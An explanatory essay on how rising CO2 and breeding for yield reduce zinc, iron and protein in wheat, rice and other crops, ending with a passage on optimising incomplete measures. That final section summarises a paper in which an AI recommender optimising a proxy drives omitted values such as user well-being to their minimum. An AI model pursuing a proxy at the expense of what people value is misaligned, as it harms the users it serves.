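Copper fell about as much as it would if the plants had taken up no extra copper. Calcium showed no clear change, and boron rose. The differences between the fall in zinc and the changes in copper, calcium, boron and phosphorus were statistically significant. The last column is rough because the 12% yield figure comes from other trials, but a different figure would move every row in the same direction, and the gaps between rows would remain.

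The pattern also varies between crops. Boron rose in rice but fell by 6.4% in soybeans. Myers and colleagues say that different soils and climates may partly explain this. *Plant stoichiometric responses to elevated CO2 vary with nitrogen and phosphorus inputs* (2015), a meta-analysis of studies from around the world, found that nitrogen concentrations in plants fell by about 12% but phosphorus by only 4%.

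So dilution can't be the only cause, at least in rice. It can still be one of several, because a higher yield spreads every nutrient in the table through more grain. We still have to explain why the supply of boron to the grain kept up with growth while the supply of copper did not.

### Losses where the harvest hardly grew

If yield doesn't change, y is 1 and dilution can't lower any concentration. This was nearly the case in a study by Tcherkez and colleagues, which compared ten varieties of bread and durum wheat grown at 400 and 550 ppm of CO2 at FACE sites in Australia, China, Germany, Italy and the United States. Yield rose significantly only at the American site. Yet across the whole data set, grain grown at 550 ppm had lower concentrations of nitrogen, magnesium and several amino acids, including threonine and methionine, which people have to get from food.

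The plants apparently gained little yield because they adjusted to the extra CO2. Their leaves contained less Rubisco, the enzyme that captures CO2, and photosynthesis rose only modestly in three countries and not at all in Germany and Italy. Tcherkez and colleagues suggest that nitrogen was a limit, since the American site received the most fertiliser, 250 kg of nitrogen per hectare. (It still had the lowest yields, because of sparse sowing and bad weather.)

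If dilution were the only cause, nutrient concentrations would fall only where yields rose. The five-country data suggest that extra CO2 can also lower the nitrogen in grain by a separate route, so grain could contain less nitrogen even in a field whose yield did not rise.

The evidence has limits. A yield change that isn't significant may still be real. With only a few plots per treatment at each site, the study could have missed a true gain of 5%, which would dilute nitrogen by nearly 5%. The fall in nitrogen also varied between sites and was very small in Australia, where the crop received the least fertiliser. Protein measured directly in the laboratory did not change significantly, possibly because the lost nitrogen came from compounds that the protein test missed. Zinc and iron, the minerals of most concern for hidden hunger, did not fall significantly either, so the study provides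 much less evidence about them than about nitrogen and magnesium.

The magnesium result is harder to explain by an unnoticed yield gain, because magnesium rose in the leaves but fell in the grain. This suggests that something hindered its movement from leaf to grain. Starch in the grain did not rise significantly, so there is no direct sign of dilution there.

Crops may sometimes yield more without losing nutrients. In *Changes in plant nutrient status following combined elevated [CO2] and canopy warming* (2023), winter wheat at 500 ppm yielded 29.6% more grain, while nitrogen and phosphorus concentrations in its shoots and roots did not change. The researchers suggest that ample fertiliser and the fairly small rise in CO2 may explain this. However, concentrations of both nutrients might still have fallen in the grain, which is the part people eat.

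### Less water flowing to the roots

Leaves take in CO2 and lose water vapour through tiny pores called stomata. When the air contains more CO2, the pores narrow, so the plant loses less water and draws less through the soil to its roots. That water carries dissolved nutrients with it, a process called mass flow, so fewer nutrients may reach the roots.

Water drawn to the roots carries much of a plant's nitrogen, calcium and magnesium, a process called mass flow. Phosphorus, potassium and most micronutrients reach the roots mainly by diffusion, moving from soil where they are plentiful to the depleted soil around the root. If weaker water flow causes the decline, nutrients that arrive by mass flow should fall more than those that arrive by diffusion. *Reduction of transpiration and altered nutrient allocation contribute to nutrient decline* (McGrath and Lobell, 2013) pooled earlier crop studies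 and found this pattern.

But the grain of individual crops does not follow the rule consistently. In rice, calcium and magnesium hardly changed, although they depend heavily on mass flow, while copper fell by more than a tenth. Water flow may matter less for rice because it often grows in flooded soil, but soybeans don't fully fit the rule either. Their calcium and magnesium fell and their phosphorus and potassium did not, as the theory predicts, but their zinc and copper fell about as much as their calcium. Zinc and iron mostly reach roots by diffusion, so weaker mass flow does not obviously explain the losses that matter most to people.

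None of the experiments that McGrath and Lobell pooled had measured water flow and nutrient uptake together. Houshmandfar, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2017), in *The relationship between transpiration and nutrient uptake in wheat*, compared the two in the same Australian FACE plots. They grew two wheat varieties at about 390 and 550 ppm CO2 in 2013 and cut samples at four stages, from early stem growth to the end of flowering. They estimated water use from weather records and a model of the leaf pores that they had fitted to about 1,500 earlier measurements at the same site.

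Water flow alone did not determine how much of each nutrient the plants took up. If it had, plants that used the same amount of water would have taken up the same amount of nutrients at either CO2 level, but the plants grown in higher CO2 took up about 50% more for each unit of water. Their pores were on average 27% less open, and they used about 24% less water (177 mm instead of 233 mm). But their uptake of nitrogen, potassium, sulphur, calcium, magnesium and manganese did not fall, and by flowering it tended to be higher.

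Other experiments support this for nitrogen. *Revisiting Why Plants Become N Deficient Under Elevated CO2* (2021) notes that the water-flow explanation assumes a fixed amount of nitrogen per unit of water. In its experiments, that amount rose with extra CO2 in every species tested, even when the plants grew no bigger.

The Australian team, however, measured only one micronutrient, manganese, so the experiment doesn't show whether uptake of zinc or iron fell. Raju and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, nevertheless write that uptake of "most micronutrients" did not fall. The season was also unusually wet, and nutrient concentrations in the plants were mostly not significantly lower that year, so there was little loss to explain. Sampling also ended at flowering, before the grain filled.

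Timing may explain why some wheat studies did find lower uptake. In *Soil warming enhances the hidden shift of elemental stoichiometry by elevated CO2* (2016), wheat given extra CO2 accumulated less potassium, calcium and magnesium in total, and the sap rising from its roots contained less of them. Root growth did not make up the difference. Houshmandfar and colleagues had also found more dilute sap in an earlier experiment. They suggest that plants given extra CO2 take up nutrients well early in the season but poorly around and after flowering, perhaps because their roots are shallower and more branched and reach less of the deep soil. If so, an experiment that stops at flowering would miss the poor uptake while the grain forms.

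### Nitrogen, nitrate and protein

Protein needs a separate explanation because a plant has to process nitrogen before it can use it. Most crops take up much of their nitrogen as nitrate. They convert it into ammonium, which they use to make amino acids and then proteins. Converting nitrate into ammonium uses a lot of energy, part of which appears to come from photorespiration, the process that follows when Rubisco reacts with oxygen instead of CO2. Extra CO2 suppresses photorespiration, so it may also slow this conversion.

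Arnold Bloom of the University of California, Davis, has produced much of the evidence for this. FoodNavigator's *Climate change and rising CO2 will reduce quality of food* reported that wheat grown with extra CO2 in his field trials processed less nitrate. Tcherkez and colleagues also found that the leaves of wheat grown with extra CO2 contained less nitrate reductase, the enzyme that begins converting nitrate.

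Rice doesn't fit this explanation well. In flooded paddies most of the available nitrogen is already ammonium, yet rice lost a slightly larger share of its protein than wheat. Slower nitrate use also doesn't directly explain why zinc or iron would fall.

Long-term field records raise another doubt. Bloom and Plant studied wheat trials in California from 1985 to 2019, when atmospheric CO2 rose by about 65 ppm, or 19%. According to *Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents* (2026), they found no change in grain protein concentration after adjusting for farming methods and weather, perhaps because the wheat had adapted its use of nitrate. This is weak evidence against the FACE results. If protein declines in proportion to the rise in CO2, the FACE figure for wheat implies a fall of only around 2.5% over the period. Other changes during those 34 years could easily hide a fall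 that small.

Another possibility is that the plants need less nitrogen. Rubisco makes up a large share of the protein in a leaf, and when CO2 is plentiful a leaf can fix as much carbon with less of it. Wheat later moves nitrogen from its leaves into the grain, so, as Ainsworth and colleagues note, less nitrogen in the leaves could mean less in the grain. Alternatively, soil nitrogen may run short because bigger plants hold more of it. *Nitrogen demand and availability* (2025) argues that such a shortage explains results on poor soils quite well, but not why leaf nitrogen also falls where the supply is adequate. Lower demand would explain the fall in well-supplied plants.

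McGrath and Lobell make a similar argument about magnesium, which plants need for chlorophyll. Plants grown in extra CO2 contain less chlorophyll, and in the pooled studies magnesium fell most in leaves and wheat stems, as one would expect if the leaves needed less. Tcherkez and colleagues found the reverse in their wheat, with more magnesium in the leaves and less in the grain. Lower demand may therefore be a real effect in some crops, but it doesn't apply generally, even for magnesium.

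### Moving zinc and iron into the grain

Zinc and iron cross several membranes on their way from the soil to the seed. Proteins called transporters carry them into the root, load them into the plant's vessels and unload them into the grain. If extra CO2 reduced the number or activity of these transporters, zinc could fall without any change in nitrogen or calcium. The rice data show this kind of uneven result.

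Some evidence supports this. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work in which transporters for zinc and iron declined in roots, stems and leaves. Studies of gene activity most often point to the ZIP family of transporters, which includes the iron transporter IRT1 and helps roots take up iron and zinc. But Raju and colleagues report that the direction and size of the response differ between rice and wheat. Gene activity is also an indirect measure, because a root can make less of a transporter and still take up as much zinc if the remaining transporters work faster.

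Conditions around the root also seem to matter. Wang and Liu give an average drop of 16.4% in nitrogen uptake per unit of root for plants grown in soil and other solid material. Uptake per unit of root tends to rise in plants grown in nutrient solution. Something about growing in soil must explain this difference, such as the shape of the root system, the microbes around it or the supply of nutrients to its surface. Fungi that live on cereal roots can deliver much of the zinc that ends up in the grain, and extra CO2 may feed them better. They may reduce the loss in some fields, but Raju and colleagues conclude that they do not reliably prevent it.

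### What C4 crops and legumes show

C4 crops such as maize and sorghum offer a way to separate the effect of dilution from that of reduced water flow. When they have enough water, extra CO2 barely increases their photosynthesis, so there should be little dilution, but their leaf pores still narrow. They should therefore keep their minerals if dilution is the main cause, but lose them much as wheat does if the main cause is weaker water flow.

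Myers and colleagues found no significant change in any nutrient in sorghum, but maize lost significant amounts of magnesium (5.7%) and phosphorus (7.1%) as well as iron. There are too few comparisons for this test to be conclusive. The sorghum result fits dilution, and if the maize losses are real, they must have some other cause. Even better data on protein would do little to distinguish dilution from impaired nitrate use. C4 plants also have very little photorespiration, so both explanations predict that their protein will not fall.

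Legumes provide a clearer test of whether the losses arise because nutrient supply fails to keep up with growth. Bacteria in their roots convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies the bacteria with sugar. Extra CO2 means more sugar, which can support more nitrogen fixation, but zinc and iron still have to come from the soil. If the explanation is right, legumes grown in higher CO2 should contain less zinc and iron but about as much protein as before.

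That is what happened in the field trials. Soybeans lost zinc and iron but no protein, and in field peas zinc fell about three times as much as protein. *Elevated CO2 Modifies N Acquisition of Medicago truncatula by Enhancing N Fixation* (2013) observed the process directly. Under extra CO2, a small relative of alfalfa fixed more nitrogen and took up less nitrate from the soil. The field comparison is convincing because protein and zinc were measured in the same seeds, so soil and weather can't explain why only zinc fell in soybeans. But it can't show whether other crops lose protein because they take up too little nitrogen or because they process nitrate poorly, since nitrogen from the bacteria avoids both problems.

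Evidence on fertiliser supports the same explanation. In an analysis that Wang and Liu cite, extra CO2 lowered wheat protein by 16.4% where soil nitrogen was low and by 9.8% where it was high.

### How far the causes are settled

It is well established that minerals and nitrogen often don't increase as much as carbon in C3 crops, that a better nitrogen supply protects protein, and that dilution alone cannot produce such uneven losses. Nobody has yet shown how much each of the other causes contributes to the fall in zinc and iron. Ainsworth and colleagues find evidence for and against every proposed mechanism, and no mechanism that holds for all nutrients, crops and environments.

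This makes the size of the losses hard to predict, even though we can expect legumes to keep their protein and C3 cereals will probably lose zinc. Rice varieties differed significantly in how much zinc and iron they lost, for reasons that remain unclear. Drought can turn a modest loss into a serious one. In lentils and faba beans, zinc and iron fell by 4% to 25%, with the largest falls in dry conditions. Nitrogen fertiliser reduces the loss of protein, but one long-term FACE study that Raju and colleagues cite found larger nutrient losses on fertile soil than on poor soil.

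Tracer experiments could separate the causes. Researchers can give plants zinc enriched in one stable isotope, such as zinc-68, at a chosen stage and later measure how much of this labelled zinc is in the roots, leaves and grain. If less of it entered the plant, the cause would be in the soil or the roots. If the normal amount entered but stayed in the leaves, the cause would be poor transport into the grain. Raju and colleagues report that few such studies have combined extra CO2 with drought and heat.

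## Does deliberately raising yield cause the same loss?

Deliberately raising yield often causes the same loss, but not always. Wheat bred for high yield tends to contain less zinc and iron than older varieties grown beside it, and in some trials the gap is two or three times the loss that extra CO2 causes. Greenhouse vegetables grown in extra CO2 also lose some zinc, but show no clear loss of iron. In one large Chinese collection, however, the newer wheat varieties contain slightly more zinc than the older ones.

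Growers and breeders deliberately pursue yield, whereas nobody raises atmospheric CO2 to grow more wheat. The FACE experiments also contain no optimiser, meaning a person or process that tries changes and keeps the ones that raise some measure. A grower who enriches a greenhouse with CO2 mainly adjusts that one variable, while a breeder compares hundreds of candidate lines, keeps the best and crosses them again, which puts far more optimisation pressure on the plant.

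### Adding CO2 in greenhouses

Many greenhouse growers add CO2 to make their plants grow faster. *Elevated CO2 decreases micronutrient Zn but not Fe in vegetables* (2025), a meta-analysis of 27 studies, found that CO2 levels of 550–1,200 ppm increased vegetable biomass by 27% (95% confidence interval 14–41%). Zinc concentration fell by 8.9% (4–14%), and iron concentration showed no clear change.

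If the plants had taken up no extra zinc, 27% more growth would have lowered the concentration by 21%. On these averages, they must have taken up about 16% more zinc, which was too little to keep the concentration from falling. The calculation is rough because the biomass average comes from 238 observations and the zinc average from only 95.

The meta-analysis sorted the same studies in two ways, by the type of facility and by what the roots grew in.

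| Growing conditions | Change in biomass | Change in zinc concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Facility: controlled environment | +23% | −7.3% |
| Facility: open-top chamber | +37% | −15% |
| Facility: FACE | no clear change | no clear change |
| Roots in nutrient solution (hydroponics) | +38% | −21% |
| Roots in pots | +20% | −6.2% |
| Roots in field soil | +44% | no clear change |

Controlled environments and hydroponics are closest to commercial practice, and zinc fell in both. In hydroponics the grower supplies the nutrients, so a shortage in the soil cannot be the cause there. But the groups contain different crops and few studies, so their exact order is unreliable. Zinc fell by 11% in fruit vegetables, such as tomatoes, cucumbers and peppers, and did not clearly change in leafy ones. Few people depend on tomatoes for their zinc, so this loss probably matters less for health than the one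 in wheat.

The evidence on leafy greens is harder to use. *Effects of Elevated CO2 on Yield and Nutritional Quality* (Ekele, Obaje and colleagues, 2026) combined 339 results from 13 studies of kale and spinach. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the treated and untreated averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A g value does not translate into a percentage. Yield rose clearly (g = 1.15). In spinach, calcium and magnesium fell but iron rose. For all minerals in both crops together, there was no significant change.

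The abstract reports that protein fell in both crops, yet the pooled category of nitrogen compounds rose. That category also includes glucosinolates, the compounds that make kale taste bitter, and several of these increased in kale, so the category's rise doesn't mean that the leaves contained more protein. The overall average of g = 1.04 is even less informative because it mixes yield with nutrients.

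The CO2 levels also varied widely. Greenhouse growers commonly aim for around 1,000 ppm, the level used in the Canadian experiments. The Korean experiments used 700–1,600 ppm, and those in Italy and Japan used 800 ppm. The American experiments ranged from 720 to 60,000 ppm, or 6% of the air, which is far more than a grower would pay for. Ekele and colleagues found larger effects at higher CO2 levels, so the extreme treatments may have raised the averages. Their analysis is good evidence that these greens grow more, but weak evidence about what nutrients a commercial crop would lose.

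### Wheat from one field since 1845

Breeders were selecting wheat for yield long before growers began buying CO2. The biggest change came in the 1960s with the Green Revolution, when breeders introduced semi-dwarf varieties. These varieties carry genes that make the plant insensitive to gibberellin, a growth hormone, so the stems stay short and more of the sugar from photosynthesis goes into the grain.

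An experiment on Broadbalk field at Rothamsted, north of London, spans this change. Staff have grown wheat there since 1843 to compare fertilisers and manures, and have stored dried grain from every harvest. They usually sowed one of the most popular varieties of the day, so the archive also records what breeders were producing. *Evidence of decreasing mineral density in wheat grain* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2008) analysed 362 of these samples from eight plots, together with stored soil.

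Concentrations of zinc, iron, copper and magnesium in Rothamsted's wheat grain stayed roughly stable from 1845 until the mid-1960s. Rothamsted switched to short-strawed wheat in 1968, and by 2000–2005 the concentrations were below the average for the old varieties by 33–49% for zinc, 25–39% for copper, 23–27% for iron and 20–27% for magnesium, depending on the plot.

Total zinc in the soil at Broadbalk had risen by 40–60% since 1860, partly from manure and air pollution, so the popular explanation that intensive farming has exhausted the soil doesn't apply there. Plants can use only some of that zinc, so Fan and colleagues also measured the part that a mild chemical extracts from the soil of one plot, and this had also risen. Plots given farmyard manure produced grain with somewhat more zinc than plots given mineral fertiliser, but grain zinc declined in much the same way on both after 1968.

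Rising CO2 can't explain much of the change either. Between 1968 and 2005 it increased by a little under 60 ppm. If zinc falls in proportion to the rise in CO2, the FACE results for wheat imply a loss of about 3% over that period, less than a tenth of the decline at Broadbalk.

That leaves the varieties. Yields in the fertilised plots jumped when the short-strawed wheat arrived, so dilution could explain the mineral loss there. But one plot has never received any fertiliser, and its yield has stayed at about one tonne per hectare for 160 years. The minerals in its grain fell in a similar way after 1968, so dilution can't be the cause in that plot.

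Fan and colleagues therefore also looked at the harvest index, the share of the plant's above-ground mass that is grain. Short-strawed wheat has a much higher harvest index because it produces less straw. While the grain fills, the plant moves sugars and minerals into it from the leaves and stems. The researchers suggest that the new varieties moved much more sugar without a matching increase in minerals. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, as harvest index helped to predict zinc, copper, magnesium and iron, and yield helped to predict all of these except iron. Together, the two accounted for only 33–56% of the variation.

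If this is right, selection for yield changed how the plant fills its grain, so farmers on poor land get grain with a lower mineral content even where the new variety yields no more than the old one.

These results come from a single site, and the original design had no repeated plots, so Fan and colleagues treated different years as repeats. They also measured whole grain, while most people in Britain eat white flour.

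### How side-by-side trials separate variety from soil and weather

An archive alone can't show that the varieties caused the decline, because the weather, the air and the farming changed over the same years. Researchers can isolate the effect of variety by sowing old and new varieties in neighbouring plots in the same season. The plants share the soil, the rain, the fertiliser and the CO2, so any consistent difference in the grain must come from the variety. Good trials repeat the comparison at several sites and in several years, since a variety that does well in one place may do badly in another.

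Rothamsted ran such a trial on Broadbalk from 1988 to 1990, growing the old long-strawed variety Squarehead's Master next to the modern Brimstone. Brimstone contained 18–29% less zinc, iron, copper and magnesium. Across the whole archive, the short-strawed varieties contained 19–28% less than the long-strawed ones. This close match is strong evidence that the change in varieties caused most of the decline at Broadbalk, although a trial of other varieties might have given a different result.

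*Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars* (Debnath, Dey and colleagues, 2023) compared a larger collection of 16 rice and 18 wheat varieties that Indian farmers had adopted very widely since the 1960s. The table shows the averages for varieties released in the 1960s and for the newest varieties, from the 2000s for rice and the 2010s for wheat.

| Crop | Yield | Zinc (mg per kg) | Iron (mg per kg) |
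|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | no significant change | 19.9 → 13.4 (−33%) | 33.6 → 23.5 (−30%) |
| Wheat | +19% | 24.3 → 17.6 (−27%) | 57.6 → 46.4 (−19%) |

Dilution alone can't explain the zinc loss in either crop. The newer rice varieties did not yield significantly more in this trial, so there was little extra grain to dilute the zinc. In wheat, a 19% higher yield with the same total zinc would have lowered the concentration by 16%, but it fell by 27%. The total zinc in the new wheats' harvested grain was therefore about 13% lower. The soil held enough available nutrients, which suggests that the newer varieties were worse at taking up zinc or moving it into the grain.

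Breeders who looked only at yield would also have missed a rise in the rice's arsenic, from 0.05 mg per kilogram in the oldest varieties to 0.80 in the newest. Debnath and colleagues suggest that breeding had damaged the mechanisms that keep toxic elements out of the grain. Because a sixteenfold rise is so large, other researchers should repeat the measurement before anyone treats it as typical of modern rice.

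The decline is milder in European wheat. *Historic insights and future potential in wheat* (El Hassouni, Afzal and colleagues, 2025) measured 63 traits in 282 varieties registered between 1961 and 2020, grown in up to eight field environments. Yield, disease resistance and baking quality had improved greatly, while mineral content had fallen slightly. The team thinks minerals fell because high-yielding varieties tend to contain less of them, and because breeders were not selecting for minerals. Most of the varieties date from after 2000, so the collection is less informative about the switch to short straw.

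China is the main exception. *Harvesting more grain zinc of wheat for human health* describes a trial of 160 historically widespread wheat varieties at one site on the North China Plain. The newer varieties were shorter, as elsewhere, but tended to contain slightly more zinc. Researchers in Mexico and Siberia have reported similar trends. One possible explanation is that Chinese breeders started from parents with unusually little zinc, so there was less to lose. One famous parent, Chinese Spring, has only 20–30 mg per kilogram.

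Other comparisons in China and elsewhere also disagree. *Did Wheat Breeding Simultaneously Alter Grain Concentrations of Macro- and Micro-Nutrient* suggests that differences in yield may be one reason, because most of these studies compared raw concentrations without adjusting for each variety's yield.

The widest survey is *Grain zinc, iron and protein concentrations of contemporary wheat cultivars fall short* (Devkota, Sileshi and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 243 field studies from 41 countries. It found that among bread wheats released between 1960 and 2024, yield rose while zinc, iron and protein all declined. Without zinc fertiliser, 82% of landraces, the traditional varieties that farmers maintained by saving seed, reached a zinc target of 38 mg per kilogram, compared with only 28.5% of modern released varieties. This comparison is less strict than a side-by-side trial, because the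 two groups may have grown in different places.

The same survey shows that high yield does not always mean low zinc. Only 31.6% of the studies that compared different wheat lines found a significant negative correlation between the two, and varieties bred for more zinc yielded about 7% more than ordinary ones. When breeders ignore zinc, its level seems to depend on which other traits come with high yield. Short-strawed varieties often contained less zinc, but different parents could produce a different result.

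### What farm and trial records can show

Records from farms and official trials cover more places and years than any experiment. They are much worse at identifying causes.

*Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents* combines China's official yields from 1980 to 2024 with grain analyses from 326 publications and other records. Between the first and last five years, yields rose 138% for wheat, 89% for maize and 49% for rice. Linear fits to the protein data slope downwards for all three crops.

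Those lines summarise the wheat and rice data poorly. The year of harvest explained only 0.4% of the variation in wheat protein and 1.8% in rice protein. Wheat protein rose from 13.5% in 1980–84 to 15.6% in 1990–94, then fell to 13.9% in 2020–24. Rice protein also rose, then fell, and ended higher than it started. If wheat had taken up no more nitrogen while its yield more than doubled, its protein concentration would have dropped by more than half. Fertiliser probably prevented this, since Chinese farmers greatly increased their use of it over the period.

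Maize had the steepest decline, at 0.058 percentage points a year. Maize is a C4 plant and gains little from extra CO2, so rising CO2 is unlikely to be the main reason. Breeding is a more likely explanation. An earlier comparison of Chinese hybrids found that starch increased from the 1960s to the 2000s. Starch manufacturers, ethanol producers and the animal feed industry all buy maize.

People generally prefer the taste and texture of rice with less protein, and breeders have selected for eating quality. Some of the protein loss in rice may therefore come from that selection rather than from raising yield.

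The data have other weaknesses. The researchers matched each grain sample with the national average yield for that year, not with the yield of the field it came from. Laboratory methods may also have changed. The reported fibre content of wheat rose from 2.8% in the late 1980s to 12.7% in 2020–24, which looks more like a change in what laboratories counted as fibre than a change in the wheat. The data also include no measurements of zinc or iron.

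In the California wheat trials mentioned earlier, by contrast, yield fell by 13% between 1985 and 2019, after allowing for temperature, water, nitrogen fertiliser and disease (Bloom and Plant, *Wheat grain yield decreased over the past 35 years*, 2021). Protein concentration stayed the same, so protein per hectare also fell by 13%.

These trials have an advantage over the Chinese record because six of their 654 varieties, known as check varieties, were grown repeatedly over at least 18 years. Breeding didn't change these six, so any trend within them must have another cause. Yield fell significantly in five of the six, and protein concentration did not change significantly in any.

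Bloom and Plant think rising CO2 is responsible. They argue that wheat adjusts to a slow rise in CO2 in ways it can't when an experiment raises the level suddenly. In their account, the enzyme Rubisco binds more manganese in place of magnesium. This slows carbon capture and speeds up the conversion of nitrate, so yield suffers but protein concentration holds steady.

The trials can't show whether rising CO2 lowered yield, because the researchers used the calendar year as a stand-in for CO2, and the two are almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.996). Any unmeasured factor that changed steadily over those 35 years could have produced the same trend. The claim that more CO2 lowers yield also conflicts with the FACE experiments, where wheat usually yielded more. Disease could explain some of the decline, since old varieties lose their resistance, but yield fell most steeply in Imperial County, a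 desert area where no infection was detected in the trials.

The California trials are therefore not a clear exception to the pattern at Broadbalk. Wheat yields did not rise in California, so the trials cannot show how a yield gain would have affected protein, and nobody measured zinc.

In both places, CO2, temperature, farming methods and the choice of varieties changed together. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of recorded factors that did not change in step, but CO2 rises almost in a straight line, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other steady trends. Side-by-side trials can isolate the effects of breeding, and FACE experiments can isolate those of CO2.

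### Did protein hold up better than zinc?

Buyers of bread wheat often test for protein because bakers need it, and some pay more for it. They rarely test for zinc, which makes no difference to a loaf. If breeders and farmers respond to what buyers reward, protein should have declined less than zinc.

The German market shows how this could work. Germany sorts wheat varieties into four baking classes when it registers them, using minimum standards for seven traits. Laboratories can estimate protein with infrared light in more than 100 samples a day, whereas the standard methods for minerals are slow. According to El Hassouni and colleagues, breeders there ignore nutritional traits. The premium for quality has also been small over the past decade, so breeders have aimed for the highest yield that still reaches a middling baking class. This leaves a rough minimum for protein but none for zinc.

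Some evidence fits this. The online chemistry magazine ChemistryViews describes a trial of 60 German winter wheats, dating from 1891 to 2010, that were all grown together in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The modern varieties contained only slightly less protein than the old ones and about the same amount of gluten, the protein that gives dough its structure, but their gluten had more glutenins and fewer gliadins. El Hassouni and colleagues likewise found that baking quality improved over the decades, even though high-yielding varieties tend to have less protein. Breeders seem to have given bakers better loaves partly by improving the protein rather than adding more of it.

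Other evidence points the opposite way. In the survey by Devkota and colleagues, 61.5% of the studies comparing wheat lines found that protein fell significantly as yield rose, nearly twice the share for zinc. In the European collection, yield and protein had a very strong negative correlation (−0.78). Paying for protein has clearly not removed the tradeoff between protein and yield. But these figures don't show whether protein or zinc declined more, because they measure how often or how closely a nutrient moves with yield, not how far it fell. Protein may also show the relationship more often because it varies less with growing conditions than zinc does.

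No study seems to have directly tested whether payment protected protein better than zinc. Comparing the small protein loss in the German trial with the large zinc loss at Broadbalk would not answer the question, because the varieties, years and fields all differed.

Even a trial that measured protein and zinc in the same grain would need a baseline, because protein could fall less than zinc for purely biological reasons. In the FACE experiments, wheat lost a larger share of its zinc than of its protein, and buyers had no influence on that difference. Wheats with more protein also tend to have more zinc, so buyers who pay for protein may be protecting some of the zinc without knowing it.

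Feed wheat could serve as the baseline, because its breeders don't have to meet the same protein standards as breeders of bread wheat. Researchers could grow old and new varieties of both kinds side by side and measure the protein and zinc in each. If payment protects protein, bread wheats should have lost less protein than feed wheats, and the two kinds should differ less in how much zinc they have lost.

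## When does optimising an incomplete measure reduce what it leaves out?

Optimising an incomplete measure reduces an omitted property when the measured and omitted properties compete for the same limited resources, and those resources don't grow fast enough to make up for what the measured property takes. The omitted property can stay the same if the two don't compete, and can improve if they support each other. This fits the mixed record of wheat breeding, where higher yield usually came with less zinc but sometimes did not. Economists and computer scientists have built models that make these conditions exact. The models also help to separate two easily confused questions, whether the omitted property falls and whether people end up worse off overall.

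### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If a factory can count pieces but not judge their quality, paying by the piece may lead workers to make more pieces but of lower quality. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores similarly feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

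In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, as when both take time from the same working day. They are complements if effort on one makes the other easier. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

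α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises, and C₁₂ describes how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measurement (σ²) only scale the rate down.

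The numerator shows the effect of competition between the tasks. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the numerator is 10. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator drops to 5. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, the numerator is zero, and the employer should not pay for measured performance at all. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the numerator rises above 10, because paying for the measured task also encourages the other one.

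Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where a fixed wage is best. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours and, on a fixed wage, will divide them as the owner asks. But with even a small bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed, since an hour spent on detail earns nothing extra. This result is extreme because the contractor in the model has no pride or reputation to protect. A real contractor would probably shift only some effort in response to a small bonus.

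### A robot that improves only part of the world

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied the same idea to AI. They describe the world by L numerical attributes, each measuring something people value. People's utility, the true objective, rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint prevents them all from being high at once. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

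They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose the process has settled with one omitted attribute still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, which would loosen the constraint and let it raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

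This need not be bad for people. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10, neither can go below zero, and people value the first twice as much as the second. The best state then has 10 of the first and none of the second, and optimising a proxy that measures only the first leads to that state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal".

In the paper's main example, the robot is a system that recommends content to users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path that starts with high diversity and well-being. No attribute can fall below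 zero.

| State | Proxy (first two) | Omitted (last two) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The omitted attributes fall from the beginning, but true value rises until all four attributes are equal. Because the constraint uses squares, lowering an attribute from 7 to 6 frees 13 units, while raising another from 1 to 2 uses only 3. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), each unit gained in the proxy takes more than one unit from the omitted attributes, and this loss grows steadily. In the last step, true value drops by 12% while the proxy rises by 1%, from 14 to 14.1. Designers who watched only the proxy would miss this loss, the steepest of all, and think that progress had almost stopped.

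Whether people end up worse off also depends on where the robot starts. From (0, 0, 10, 0), with a true value of 10, the same final state would be an improvement. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where the squares add up to only 52, the robot could reach (5, 5, 5, 5) without lowering any attribute. Raising the proxy has to lower the omitted attributes only once the constraint leaves no spare room.

In the table, the minimum of zero limits the damage. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes:

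- For any given level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough up or down must make the state either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. The first condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that people gain less from each additional unit of resources devoted to it.

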